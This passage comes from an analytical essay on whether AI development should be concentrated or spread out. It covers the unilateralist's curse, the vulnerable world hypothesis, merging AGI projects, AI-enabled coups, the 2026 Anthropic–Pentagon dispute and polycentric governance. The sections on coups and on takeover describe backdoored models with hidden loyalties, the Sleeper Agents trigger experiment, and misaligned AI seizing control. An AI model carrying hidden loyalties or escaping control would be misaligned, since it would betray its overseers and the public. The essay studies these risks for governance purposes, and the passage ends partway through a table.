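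Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that the two countries would probably have to agree to slow down together.

### One mistaken release is enough

Several developers can cause harm even if they aren't racing and all mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers a group of altruistic agents who can each take an action that affects everyone. If each relies on their own judgement, somebody will act more often than is best for the group, because it takes only one agent who underestimates the harm enough to go ahead.

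Suppose ten developers each have a model that nobody should release, and each has a 5% chance of releasing it. If their decisions are independent, the chance of at least one release is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 50 developers it is 92%. To keep the total risk from ten developers at 5%, each would have to reduce its own chance of release to about 0.5%.

Independent judgement makes a panel of models more accurate when they vote, but it raises the risk of a wrong release when any one developer can act alone. If all ten developers relied on the same test, they would make the same decision and the chance of a wrong release would stay at 5%. If six of the ten had to agree to a release, independent errors would lead to a wrong one only about three times in a million.

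Bostrom and colleagues therefore propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes the opposite view. Letting developers act alone does make beneficial releases more likely. Suppose a model is worth releasing, but each of the ten developers has a 50% chance of wrongly holding it back. All ten would hold it back only 0.1% of the time, whereas the six-vote rule would block the release 62% of the time.

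The unilateralist's curse matters most when a mistaken release does more harm than a mistaken refusal to release. Publishing the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model is a clear case, because a developer that withholds the weights can still publish them later, but can't take them back once they are public.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* makes the narrower objection that agents who allow for their own fallibility largely escape the problem. Suppose a developer starts with even odds that a model is safe, and its tests are right 95% of the time. A favourable result raises the odds to 19 to 1. If the developer then learns that a rival's equally good, independent test was unfavourable, the odds return to even. A second such result from another rival lowers them to 1 to 19, and the developer should hold back.

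This would work only if developers shared their test results, since a rival may stay silent for commercial reasons. The developer most confident in its own judgement is also the least likely to make the correction.

### Wider access reaches more people with bad aims

A judgement that is correct about most users can still be wrong about a few. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, a co-author of both of these models, thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction if it were easy, whatever the punishment. If the rate were exactly one in a million, an AI model with a million randomly chosen users would have a 63% chance of reaching at least one such person, and one with ten million users would almost certainly do so. Most of these people would still lack the skill or materials to do much damage, so the danger depends on how far the AI model makes up for what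 they lack.

The owner of a closed model can fix a failed safeguard or ban someone who misuses the model, but users of an open-weight model can train the safeguards out of their own copies.

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) attributes the rise to hacking software that directs AI agents, many of which run on cheap open models or on closed models accessed through illegal resellers. Security teams originally designed this type of software to test their own defences. One such program, Artex, was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October.

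The NCSC's report is good evidence that AI makes attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. It is weaker evidence that open weights in particular are dangerous, because the agency did not separate attacks that used open models from those that used resold access. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, their attacks were easy to detect, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

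Open models may not stay limited to familiar attacks. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that an independent evaluation found the Chinese open model Kimi 2.5 competitive with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on structured cybersecurity tasks, though worse at finding and exploiting flaws. Kimi came out one to two months after them. MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has since warned that open models could soon match the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber. If they do, the safeguards on a closed model will delay determined attackers only until an open model catches up.

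### From a vulnerable world to central control

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. The worst case would be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Nuclear weapons could have been a danger that grows with the number of developers. They require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few organisations can produce. Bostrom imagines that people could instead have made a bomb by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. In that scenario, a government could not have kept the method secret for ever or confiscated all the glass, and people would have destroyed city after city.

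The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, nobody can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of over half of global output for more than a decade.

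In Bostrom's other examples, disaster could happen even if no one wanted destruction. A weapon might give whoever struck first such an advantage that frightened states would use it. Millions of people might each do slight damage for a small gain, as with a more severe form of global warming. An experiment might accidentally destroy everything because of a hidden flaw. AI could plausibly produce the first danger, and Bostrom lists AI among the technologies that might.

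He considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe:

1. *Stop technology.* This would be unrealistic and ruinous, although restricting particular lines of research may be sensible.
2. *Change people's motives.* Bostrom thinks that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would reduce the danger from them by only about 5% to 10%. Suppose the number needed to devastate civilisation could be anywhere from one to 100,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number willing would then make a difference in at most log₁₀ 2 / 5, or 6%, of cases.
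3. *Police people before they act.* This could stop individuals, but it would not stop states from attacking one another.
4. *Govern the world.* A global authority could restrain states and make every one of them police its own people.

Protecting the world against most "black balls", Bostrom's term for technologies that by default destroy the civilisation that invents them, would require both preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while AI checks the recordings for suspicious behaviour. The system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of global output. States would have to build it before they knew what the danger was, because a blogger might publish instructions for a destructive technology only hours or days before someone used them.

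Bostrom thinks nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true or conclude that governments should build such a system. A world government would be a single point of failure, and if a harmful ideology took hold in it, people might never be free to show that another way was better. The strength of his argument for central control depends on how likely the hypothesis is. The cyberattacks of 2026 do not make the hypothesis much more likely, since defenders could have prevented nearly all of them.

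Preventing a particular danger may require much less than a world government. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that not everyone could buy a machine to make it themselves. Similarly, a few companies could host the models most useful for building weapons, while other models stayed open. This restriction would work only while few developers could train such models, and training across many small sites would make the restriction harder to enforce.

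### Building defences first

Buterin's defensive acceleration, which puts protective technologies first, might reduce the danger without central control. If defences are open to everyone, people can protect themselves without an authority that watches them. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is similar, but it also calls for slowing dangerous technologies. His examples of work to speed up include better ways to monitor disease outbreaks and detect secret weapons programmes.

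AI is already helping to defend software. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that programmers fixed more than a thousand flaws in the kernel, or core, of Linux alone in October. But David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough. An attacker loses little when an AI agent makes a mistake, whereas a defender's agent might shut down a hospital's computers.

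The time users take to install repairs is also an obstacle. Suppose a defender and an attacker learn of a flaw on the same day. The defender needs two days to write a repair, users take up to 30 more days to install it, and the attacker needs three days to prepare an attack. The slowest users are exposed for 29 days. If AI lets the defender write the repair and the attacker prepare the attack in an hour each, those users are exposed for 30 days, because installation takes as long as before.

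Defensive acceleration therefore depends on protection reaching people quickly and cheaply enough to offset what attackers gain. This is plausible for software that updates itself, but less so for a new disease, where protection requires manufacturing a vaccine and giving it to billions of people. Bostrom adds that the approach cannot work where attackers keep the advantage even after both sides' technology has fully matured.

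### More eyes on flaws

Raymond's argument that bugs are easier to find and fix when many people examine the code also supports openness as a defence. British government teams have tried this approach with AI. *When AI leaves the lab* describes one team that passed public code through six stages of AI agents, each of which challenged the one before. In one case, an agent downgraded a problem after finding a backup mechanism. A team member still checked every line and dealt with false alarms.

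Attackers can read public code too. For this reason, the NCSC expects people to use frontier AI extensively to find flaws in open-source software, according to Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI*.

Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws. Defenders find and repair 90% of them, while attackers independently find 10%. On average, attackers are left with 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10 flaws they can use, and they may need only one. If defenders find and repair 99.9%, the average falls to 0.1. Having more people look for flaws can therefore give defenders the advantage if the number of flaws is limited, defenders repair them faster than new code adds more, and users install the repairs.

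The argument is weaker for dangerous abilities in open-weight models. Someone who wants a model's help to attack a power station has no reason to install a safer version. Openness still offers some protection, because researchers who study the weights can warn possible victims and help them prepare.

### Rivals who expose each other

A company that hides a dangerous flaw is more likely to be caught if its competitors can test its models and publish what they find. If there is only one developer, outsiders might lack the skill or computing power to challenge its assurances. Several developers can also give a government more than one expert opinion, if they do not share the same blind spots.

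In the race model, news that a rival is close behind can make a strong team take more risks, so it may be safer for developers to publish failures and safety practices than details of how capable their next model will be. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy about capabilities can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

Rivals can limit harm by exposing a developer's failures only if the first failures are visible and small enough to survive. That is reasonable to assume for a chatbot that leaks private data, because rivals can report the leak and customers can leave. But if an open-weight model could help somebody start a pandemic, a competitor who discovers the danger after release can't get the copies back.

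## Dangers that grow when few control AI

Merging the companies that train frontier models would end the race between them and leave fewer organisations that could release something dangerous by mistake. It would also centralise political control over training, however many data centres the merged organisation used. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society should prepare for very powerful AI, compares having one project with having several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. "Western" here means American, because Forethought expects no other Western country to contend. The US government could create a single project by merging the existing ones or by shutting down all but the leader.

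Forethought's best guess is that centralising AGI development in a single project would be "probably net bad", because it would put too much power in one place. It holds that view loosely, but thinks nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good. It also argues that high costs point to a small number of projects but don't make a single one inevitable. If AGI earned $300 billion and cost $100 billion to train, two projects splitting the revenue equally would each take in $150 billion and still make a profit.

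### Racing

A single American project would end the race between American companies. Forethought expects this to help, but perhaps only a little, because teams inside one project can also compete, and regulation could restrain the companies without merging them. Merging them would also end the benefits of competition, which leads companies to examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

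Pooling all American chips could lengthen or shorten the United States' lead over China. A longer lead would give the United States more time to pause between human-level AI and superintelligence, when Forethought thinks safety work would be most valuable. Suppose American developers are 24 months from superhuman AI and Chinese developers are 30 months away. If pooling saves the Americans six months and China doesn't react, the lead doubles from six months to 12. If China merges its own developers in response and saves nine months, the lead shrinks to three.

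Bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas might also make the project slower than the companies it replaced. A government that had merged its companies to beat China could find it politically hard to use any lead for a pause.

Some readers of the analysis saw the bureaucracy as an advantage, since slower progress leaves more time to make AI safe. One cited nuclear fusion, where many groups were learning quickly in the 1960s until research centralised and progress became very slow. Another replied that fusion had probably needed better magnets and materials, and that research centralised because the problem was hard. One of the analysts answered that a slowdown caused by incompetence would hurt safety work too. That seems right, though a single project that does everything badly might still be less dangerous than several that do everything well except safety.

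### Concentration of power

Forethought is more confident that a single AI project would increase these dangers. Such a project would have more resources than any one of several competing projects, and nobody of similar strength could restrain it. It would have less reason to sell its best systems, because no competitor would be selling anything similar, so everyone else would have to use weaker AI. It would also be closer to the government, because a president has limited time and can be much more involved in one project than in five.

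It is uncertain how much merging the companies would concentrate power. The merger would matter less if one company was going to pull far ahead anyway. Forethought also describes an unlikely case in which merging would make power less concentrated. Separate companies might advance so fast that the United States came to dominate the world, whereas a slow, merged project would let China keep up.

### Theft

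A single project could use the government's best security and would have fewer systems to defend. One reader argued that several projects are only as secure as the weakest. Suppose each of five projects has an independent 10% chance of having its weights stolen. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A single project would be safer unless its greater value attracted attacks strong enough to push its own risk above 41%. But if only the leading model is worth stealing, a single project is safer only if its risk is below the leader's 10%, and it could easily be higher.

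Forethought adds that some weak points, such as employees and buildings, increase with a project's total size, so a big enough project could be more exposed than several small ones. Another reader objected that this compares a large project with small ones that have fewer staff and chips in total. If the totals stayed the same, the reader argued, merging should leave less to defend, such as one set of software components instead of three.

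Forethought can't tell whether merging AI companies into one project would make theft more or less likely overall. It expects a single project to help more against ordinary thieves than against China, which has the means for a serious attack and would have a stronger motive. The government could also provide or require strong security at several companies, which would weaken the security argument for merging them.

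### How likely is takeover by AI itself?

A human dictatorship is a danger only if humans stay in charge. AI that pursued goals its developers never intended might seize control from all of them, and one reader argued that Forethought's conclusion depends on thinking this unlikely. Forethought's analysts put the chance of catastrophe from such misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do, and acknowledge that they have not modelled the trade-off.

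A simple model shows how much that number matters. Suppose that a single project would cut the chance of AI takeover by a fifth but raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship by 3 percentage points, and that the two outcomes are equally bad.

| Chance of AI takeover with several projects | Reduction from having one project | Net effect on the chance of either disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 point | 2 points worse |
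| 15% | 3 points | No change |
| 40% | 8 points | 5 points better |

People who disagree about the first column often disagree about the second too. Forethought doubts that a single project would reduce the risk of takeover much, because it expects the race with China to intensify. If the reduction were zero, merging would be a mistake in every row. Someone who favours merging because they fear AI takeover therefore also needs to argue that a single project would use its position to be careful.

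A human coup may also make an AI takeover more likely. A reader commenting on Forethought's later report *AI-enabled coups* (2025) argued that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it, and can't easily have other humans supervise it. A misaligned system could then seize power for itself. If so, even people who worry only about misaligned AI have a reason to prevent human coups.

### Coups that need few accomplices

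Seizing a country has always required the help of many people, such as soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom can refuse or warn others. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, each with an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI can do the work of all but 20, that chance rises to 82%. *AI-enabled coups* describes three ways AI could make other people's cooperation unnecessary.

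The first is a workforce of AI systems loyal to one leader. A head of state might replace officials and soldiers with AI that follows the leader's orders instead of the law, much as Harari expects AI to replace a dictator's informers. The leader could do this openly, since it could look like an ordinary efficiency measure. This route is the slowest, because physical force would still require people until militaries had many capable robots.

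Someone with access to training could give a model a hidden loyalty, teaching it to behave normally in tests but to serve a particular person when a certain situation arises. If that model helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and armies or ministries might later install the resulting models without knowing about it. Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that models can be trained to change their behaviour on a cue. They trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024, and standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour. Nobody has shown that a loyalty as complex as helping with a coup would survive several generations of models.

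The third route is exclusive access to the strongest systems. A few people leading a company or government could plan, hack or design weapons with AI that nobody else had. They would no longer need to recruit experts, who might ask what the work was for. Automated AI research makes this more plausible, because a small lead could grow quickly before outsiders learned of it.

A single project makes the last two routes easier. It has no rival with similar systems and no commercial pressure to release its best systems, and few people outside it would have the skill to find a hidden loyalty. Forethought notes, however, that fierce competition gives a chief executive an excuse to skip the checks that would catch such a loyalty.

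### Values that nobody can change later

Dictatorships have usually been temporary because rulers die, allies desert them, and better-run countries overtake theirs. AI workers that never desert would remove one of these weaknesses. Forethought worries that a group controlling explosive economic growth could also take over the rest of the world, leaving no rival country to overtake it. Even a well-meaning group could do lasting harm if it built its own idea of a good society into every powerful AI system, because people would have less chance to try other ways of living and compare them.

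The claim that such a regime could be permanent is the most speculative part of the argument. AI that was loyal to one person would need some instruction about whom to serve after that person's death, and heirs might fight over this, as they often have over smaller inheritances. But even a regime that lasted only a century would be a disaster, and outsiders with comparable AI would be the people best able to end it.

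### One project for several countries

An American monopoly would still have China to race against, so some people have proposed an international one. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis suggested a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, that would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would forbid such work everywhere else, support the consortium jointly and share its benefits. Companies could still make AI for narrow purposes. The three claim that this would significantly reduce the risk of general-purpose systems escaping control, but they give no figure and set aside how to enforce the ban and whether governments would agree to it.

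In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, full precautions always work, and a single team would take them all because it would gain nothing by skipping any. In reality, a careful monopoly can still make a mistake, and there would be no competitor to notice it.

Sharing control among governments should make a coup harder, because officials from each country would watch the others. Cheating is the greater problem. One reader of Forethought's analysis doubted that anyone could stop spies from passing what the shared project learned to secret data centres in Moscow and Washington, or that governments would put more effort into the shared project than into their own. Methods for training one model across many small sites would make this cheating easier to hide. If governments did cheat, the race would continue, but fewer people would know about it.

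Forethought mentions a milder alternative in which companies stay separate but need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. This would centralise one decision without giving that body all the staff, chips and weights.

### Who decides what Claude may do?

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026 shows that control over a model can be divided even when a single company trained it. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions on military use but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

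The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts. On 24 February, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk and exclude it, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to comply. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it.

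Each party controlled something different. Anthropic had trained the model and written the terms, but it could not see the department's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a copy once the department had it. The two restrictions existed only in a contract. The department, as the customer, decided what to ask the model and had each new version tested before use. The government could threaten to ban the company or commandeer its work, which an ordinary customer can't do.

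Hegseth had relied on two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a court filing, and each led to a case in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and denied it due process. According to MeriTalk, her ruling permanently blocked the designation under one of the laws but left the department free to choose another supplier lawfully. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported the next day that an appeal was likely.

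On 25 September, however, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the department's other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the conclusion that using Claude in the department's systems posed a national-security risk. Both rulings can stand because they concern separate decisions under separate laws. The government had made that argument before the September ruling, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

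On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because the court had reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018. Unless it does, the department can keep Claude out of its systems.

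The existence of other developers both weakened and protected Anthropic's position. Hegseth told the company that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, so one refusal could not stop the military from doing what it wanted. If Anthropic had been the only developer, its refusal would have mattered far more, but the government would also have had a much stronger reason to compel it. In a government-run project, there might have been nobody in a position to refuse. Competition also left independent experts who could support Anthropic. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting their rival, which would have been riskier if they had all worked on the same project.

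In its memorandum, the department gave reasons that resembled the fear of hidden loyalties, warning of a "black box" with possible "hidden biases or backdoors". But in the California case, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in this respect than any other such model. The worry is therefore a reason to test every supplier, including the ones the department prefers.

Courts were a slower and less certain check than the California ruling alone suggests. Judge Lin temporarily blocked one designation within four weeks, but her final ruling took six months. In April, the appeals court declined to suspend the other, partly because it did not want to manage how the military obtained vital AI during an active conflict. Someone attempting a coup could well claim a similar emergency.

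### Making a single project less dangerous

Forethought thinks the choice between one AI project and several matters less than getting a good version of whichever is chosen. It suggests limiting a single project to pretraining and safety testing, and requiring it to share models close to its best with several private companies, which could adapt them and compete to sell access. The project might also have to disclose what its systems can do and how it assesses their risks, and rules could bar it from lobbying, buying advertisements or investing in the media.

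To guard against coups directly, *AI-enabled coups* recommends training AI to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, having outsiders inspect models for hidden loyalties, and giving several parties access to the strongest systems. Inspection has to start early, because a model that already has a hidden loyalty can't be trusted to examine its successor.

Forethought admits that most of these measures work only as long as the project keeps to them. A company with competitors has to sell its products to avoid bankruptcy, but a monopoly would sell them only as long as the policy lasted. Forethought says it has seen no plan nearly strong enough to stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power.

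Sharing weights is harder to reverse than a promise of access. Forethought suggests keeping a leading company from pulling too far ahead by making it sell its competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Epoch AI reports that the compute used for frontier training grows fivefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold gap in raw compute is about 17 months of progress, and better algorithms would shorten that. A similar rule for a single project would leave other organisations with strong models even if the project's leaders later broke every other rule. It would also give thieves more places to steal the weights from, so the companies that received them would need security almost as good as the project's own.

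## Dividing control between levels

Bodies other than the developer can make many of the decisions about a frontier model, no matter who trains it. A national agency could set the security rules for the model's weights, for example, while doctors decide how hospitals use the model. Political scientists call a system of partial, overlapping powers like this polycentric governance.

### How farmers share water in Valencia

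The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems that many people share. The ecologist Garrett Hardin had argued in 1968 that the users of such a commons will ruin it, because each gains by taking more while everyone shares the damage. Ostrom found communities in Switzerland, Spain, Japan and the Philippines that had avoided this without state control or private ownership, some for centuries, though many other communities had failed.

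Around Valencia, in eastern Spain, the farmers on each canal form an association that divides the water. Where farmers take turns, a farmer whose turn is ending may want to keep the gate open longer, but the next farmer is waiting and will notice. Disputes go to the Tribunal de las Aguas, a water court made up of representatives from the canals. It has met outside the cathedral every Thursday for at least five centuries.

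In the Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, Alex Chalmers applies Ostrom's findings to AI. Long-lived commons tended to share these features:

- The people who use the resource, and suffer if it is badly run, govern it.
- Users monitor one another in the course of their ordinary work, and learn from this whether the rules suit local conditions.
- Several checks overlap, so that one failure doesn't lead to general cheating.
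- Local bodies belong to larger ones, which handle what they can't settle alone.

Ostrom looked at failures as well as successes, so these features do more than describe groups that happened to survive. But the groups in her main study had between 50 and 15,000 members, while a popular chatbot has hundreds of millions of users.

### When to decide locally

In *Fiscal Federalism* (1972), the economist Wallace Oates offered a rule, the decentralisation theorem, for choosing which level of government should decide how much of a public service to provide. If the service affects only the area that receives it, and would cost no less if a central government provided it, letting each area choose its own amount is at least as good as setting any uniform amount, and better if the areas' needs differ. A central decision can be better if it brings economies of scale, or if one area's choice has spillovers,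 meaning effects on people elsewhere.

Suppose two medical specialties use the same AI tool and must decide what share of its answers a doctor should recheck. Considering only its own costs, one specialty does best rechecking 60% of answers and the other 20%. A specialty loses $1 million a year if it is 10 percentage points away from its best level, $4 million if it is 20 points away and $9 million if it is 30 points away. Unchecked answers may also harm outsiders, such as patients of other doctors who rely on the same records. The table gives the total yearly cost, assuming the centre chooses the best possible rule or minimum.

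| Harm to outsiders for each 10% of a specialty's answers left unchecked | Each specialty decides | One rule for both | Central minimum, with freedom to be stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $8 million | $0 |
| $2 million | $24 million | $30 million | $23 million |
| $4 million | $48 million | $48 million | $44 million |
| $6 million | $72 million | $62 million | $62 million |

Without spillovers, a single rule is worthwhile only if it saves more than $8 million in administrative costs. As spillovers grow, local choice becomes the worst option. The minimum is never worse than the alternatives here, because it makes the lenient specialty take more care without forcing the strict one to take less.

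Oates assumed that a centre would impose the same level of a public good everywhere. A centre that knew each specialty's needs could set different rules for each, so his theorem depends partly on Hayek's claim that such knowledge is hard to collect.

### Three decisions about AI

The security of frontier weights fits both of Oates's exceptions. Thieves could use a stolen model to harm people anywhere, so its developer would bear only part of the damage. Governments also know more than companies about foreign spies, and they need to gather that knowledge only once. Customers can't see how well a company guards its servers, so they can't do the easy monitoring that Ostrom described. A government therefore has good reason to set minimum standards and send inspectors, but it doesn't need to hold the weights itself, as it would in a single national project.

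Thresholds for dangerous capabilities are the test results at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. Chalmers accepts that these thresholds and the security of model weights need some coordination by one or more states. But he warns against using a single set of rules to break the power of AI companies, and cites Ostrom's late work on climate change. She thought cities, regions and countries should cut emissions in parallel instead of waiting for a global treaty, because they would try different methods and learn more.

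The comparison with climate change does not hold for the most dangerous models. If nine of ten equal emitters halve their emissions, the total falls by 45%. But if one of ten developers publishes weights that could help someone make a biological weapon, anyone can get them, even if the other nine withhold theirs. Parallel efforts are useful for working out how to test models, but a minimum standard has to cover every developer that could build a model this dangerous.

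Clinical use is closest to the Valencian case. A cancer tool mainly affects cancer doctors and their patients, and Chalmers argues that doctors who use it create the knowledge needed to govern it. He would therefore rely on existing institutions, such as professional bodies. A licensing body could refuse to certify practices that use an unsafe tool. An insurer could charge more where doctors ignore professional norms, and a hospital could refuse to buy products that fall short of them. As with panels of AI models, these overlapping checks add little if all three rely on the same test.

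Detecting rare errors still requires a larger body. Suppose a tool seriously harms one patient in 10,000. A hospital that uses it on 2,000 patients a year would see one case every five years on average, and might not suspect the tool. If 500 such hospitals pooled their reports, they would see about 100 cases a year.

### Communities or professions?

Chalmers offers this plan as an alternative to participatory AI governance, which would give more authority to the people AI affects most. He associates the movement with the Algorithmic Justice League, the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). He traces its ideas to nineteenth-century anarchists and to Murray Bookchin, an American theorist who wanted citizens' assemblies to run their towns and form federations. By his account, the activists also want communities to own the infrastructure for small, specialised models,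 and they want nobody to build certain systems, such as facial recognition.

In a passage Chalmers quotes, AI Now describes the field of AI as "constituted by the logics of a few dominant tech firms". DAIR paid data workers in Kenya, Syria, Venezuela and Germany to document their own working conditions. DAIR's reasoning is close to Ostrom's, since a Kenyan content moderator knows things about the job that an American researcher can't. But AI Now doesn't want communities to replace regulators. *Confronting Tech Power* (2023), by its leaders Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, calls for stronger competition policy and for requiring companies to show that their products do no harm.

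Chalmers asks who would count as the community, and how it would stop an articulate minority from taking over. He writes that the people who attend participatory design sessions are usually activists, academics and professionals. Somebody would also have to pay for the computers, set technical standards and settle disputes over data, and he doubts that voluntary agreement could achieve this. He repeats Karl Marx's objection to the anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, that changing the owners doesn't decentralise production if the process itself requires centralisation.

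The point about money is persuasive for frontier models, but much less so for small ones. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built speech recognition for the Māori language from recordings that speakers volunteered, and it controls the data. It was fairly clear who the community was in that case. Chalmers also argues that small models would mean giving up public goods such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But AlphaFold is a specialised model, far smaller than a frontier language model, although a rich company built it.

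Some AI communities already govern themselves. The Reflexive Machine's *Governing the Ungovernable* (2025) describes a study in which Luis Lozano Paredes applied Ostrom's principles to three of them. Prime Intellect writes rules into blockchain programs and gives token holders votes in proportion to their holdings. EleutherAI began as an online chat group with no formal membership, whose volunteers built language models in public. Hugging Face, a company that hosts hundreds of thousands of models, sets policies but lets users help to moderate and document the models. Lozano Paredes concludes that such arrangements can complement state regulation or replace it. The cases better support the claim that they can complement it, because they show people managing projects they chose to join. None of the three communities had to restrain a powerful developer that refused to cooperate.

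### Professions have interests too

A reader's comment on the Cosmos Institute site raises two objections to Chalmers's own plan. One is that workers may call a technology unsafe when their real concern is that it threatens their jobs. The reader's examples are conductors and taxi drivers, but radiologists could do the same. Chalmers sees the same danger of capture in community assemblies. A central minimum can't correct it, because a minimum only stops a profession from being too lenient, and here the profession would be too strict.

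Valencia's court has a partial answer. When it tries a farmer from one side of the river, representatives of canals on the other side propose the verdict. Similarly, patients and doctors from other specialties could share the decision on a tool that might replace radiologists, and the radiologists' professional body could be required to publish its evidence.

The reader's other objection is that AI users are unlike the communities Ostrom studied, whose members both consumed a resource and wanted to preserve it. People who fish too much damage their own future catch, but many people who misuse AI harm only others. Copying a model also leaves the original intact, so overuse is rarely the problem.

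A shared resource may be in short supply even if nobody can use it up. Hall (2026), in *There is no posttraining data commons*, explains that early language models learned largely from public text that people had written for other reasons. About 60% of GPT-3's training data came from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Later training needs tasks for models to practise on, and there is no comparable public collection of these. Ostrom's rules for sharing scarce water offer little help in persuading people to create something new.

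### Open development on one cluster

The Marin project, which David Hall and Percy Liang began at Stanford University in 2024, shares the knowledge behind its models but trains them in one place. Anyone can read its code, data recipe and discussions, and follow its training runs live. Its largest model has 535 billion weights, about 23 billion of which are active for each token. According to Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026), the project trained it on Nvidia chips at the cloud company CoreWeave. *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), by the non-profit Open Athena, reports that the compute was a gift from the foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife, Lori. Open Athena employs the project's ten full-time staff.

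Marin published a forecast of the model's score on a standard benchmark, based on runs 300 times smaller. Outsiders can compare the forecast with the result, so the project can't hide a failure. This resembles the monitoring in Valencia, since people who follow the run for their own research can also check it.

*Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that the model finished pretraining on 5 November 2026, almost four weeks before the announced date. It had trained on 18 trillion tokens. Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026) gives the planned compute as about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, between five and six times what Covenant-72B used. A small team with one donated cluster has therefore trained on a larger scale than the strangers who worked together over the internet on Covenant-72B.

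The model is still far from the frontier. It was trained on 768 chips, and even if each counts as three H100s, that is only 0.13% of the computing power OpenAI was using in December 2025. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) puts Snowball, a smaller Marin model released in October, nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Dial writes that the project aims to approach the frontier, not to be users' first choice. This is reasonable for research, because a model that scientists can study in full remains useful even when better ones exist.

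Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, wants public and philanthropic money to fund a much larger research commons. His *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* puts the full cost of training a new version of a frontier model in the billions of dollars, and concedes that even a well-funded commons won't match the largest companies' budgets. The commons would also depend on its donors. If the Huangs stopped giving to Marin, its knowledge would survive, but it might not be able to train its next large model.

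### A federal minimum

Three proposals before the US Congress would divide power between the federal government and the states. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. As of 4 December 2026, none had become law.

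| Proposal | Who tests models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Models must meet government safety standards |
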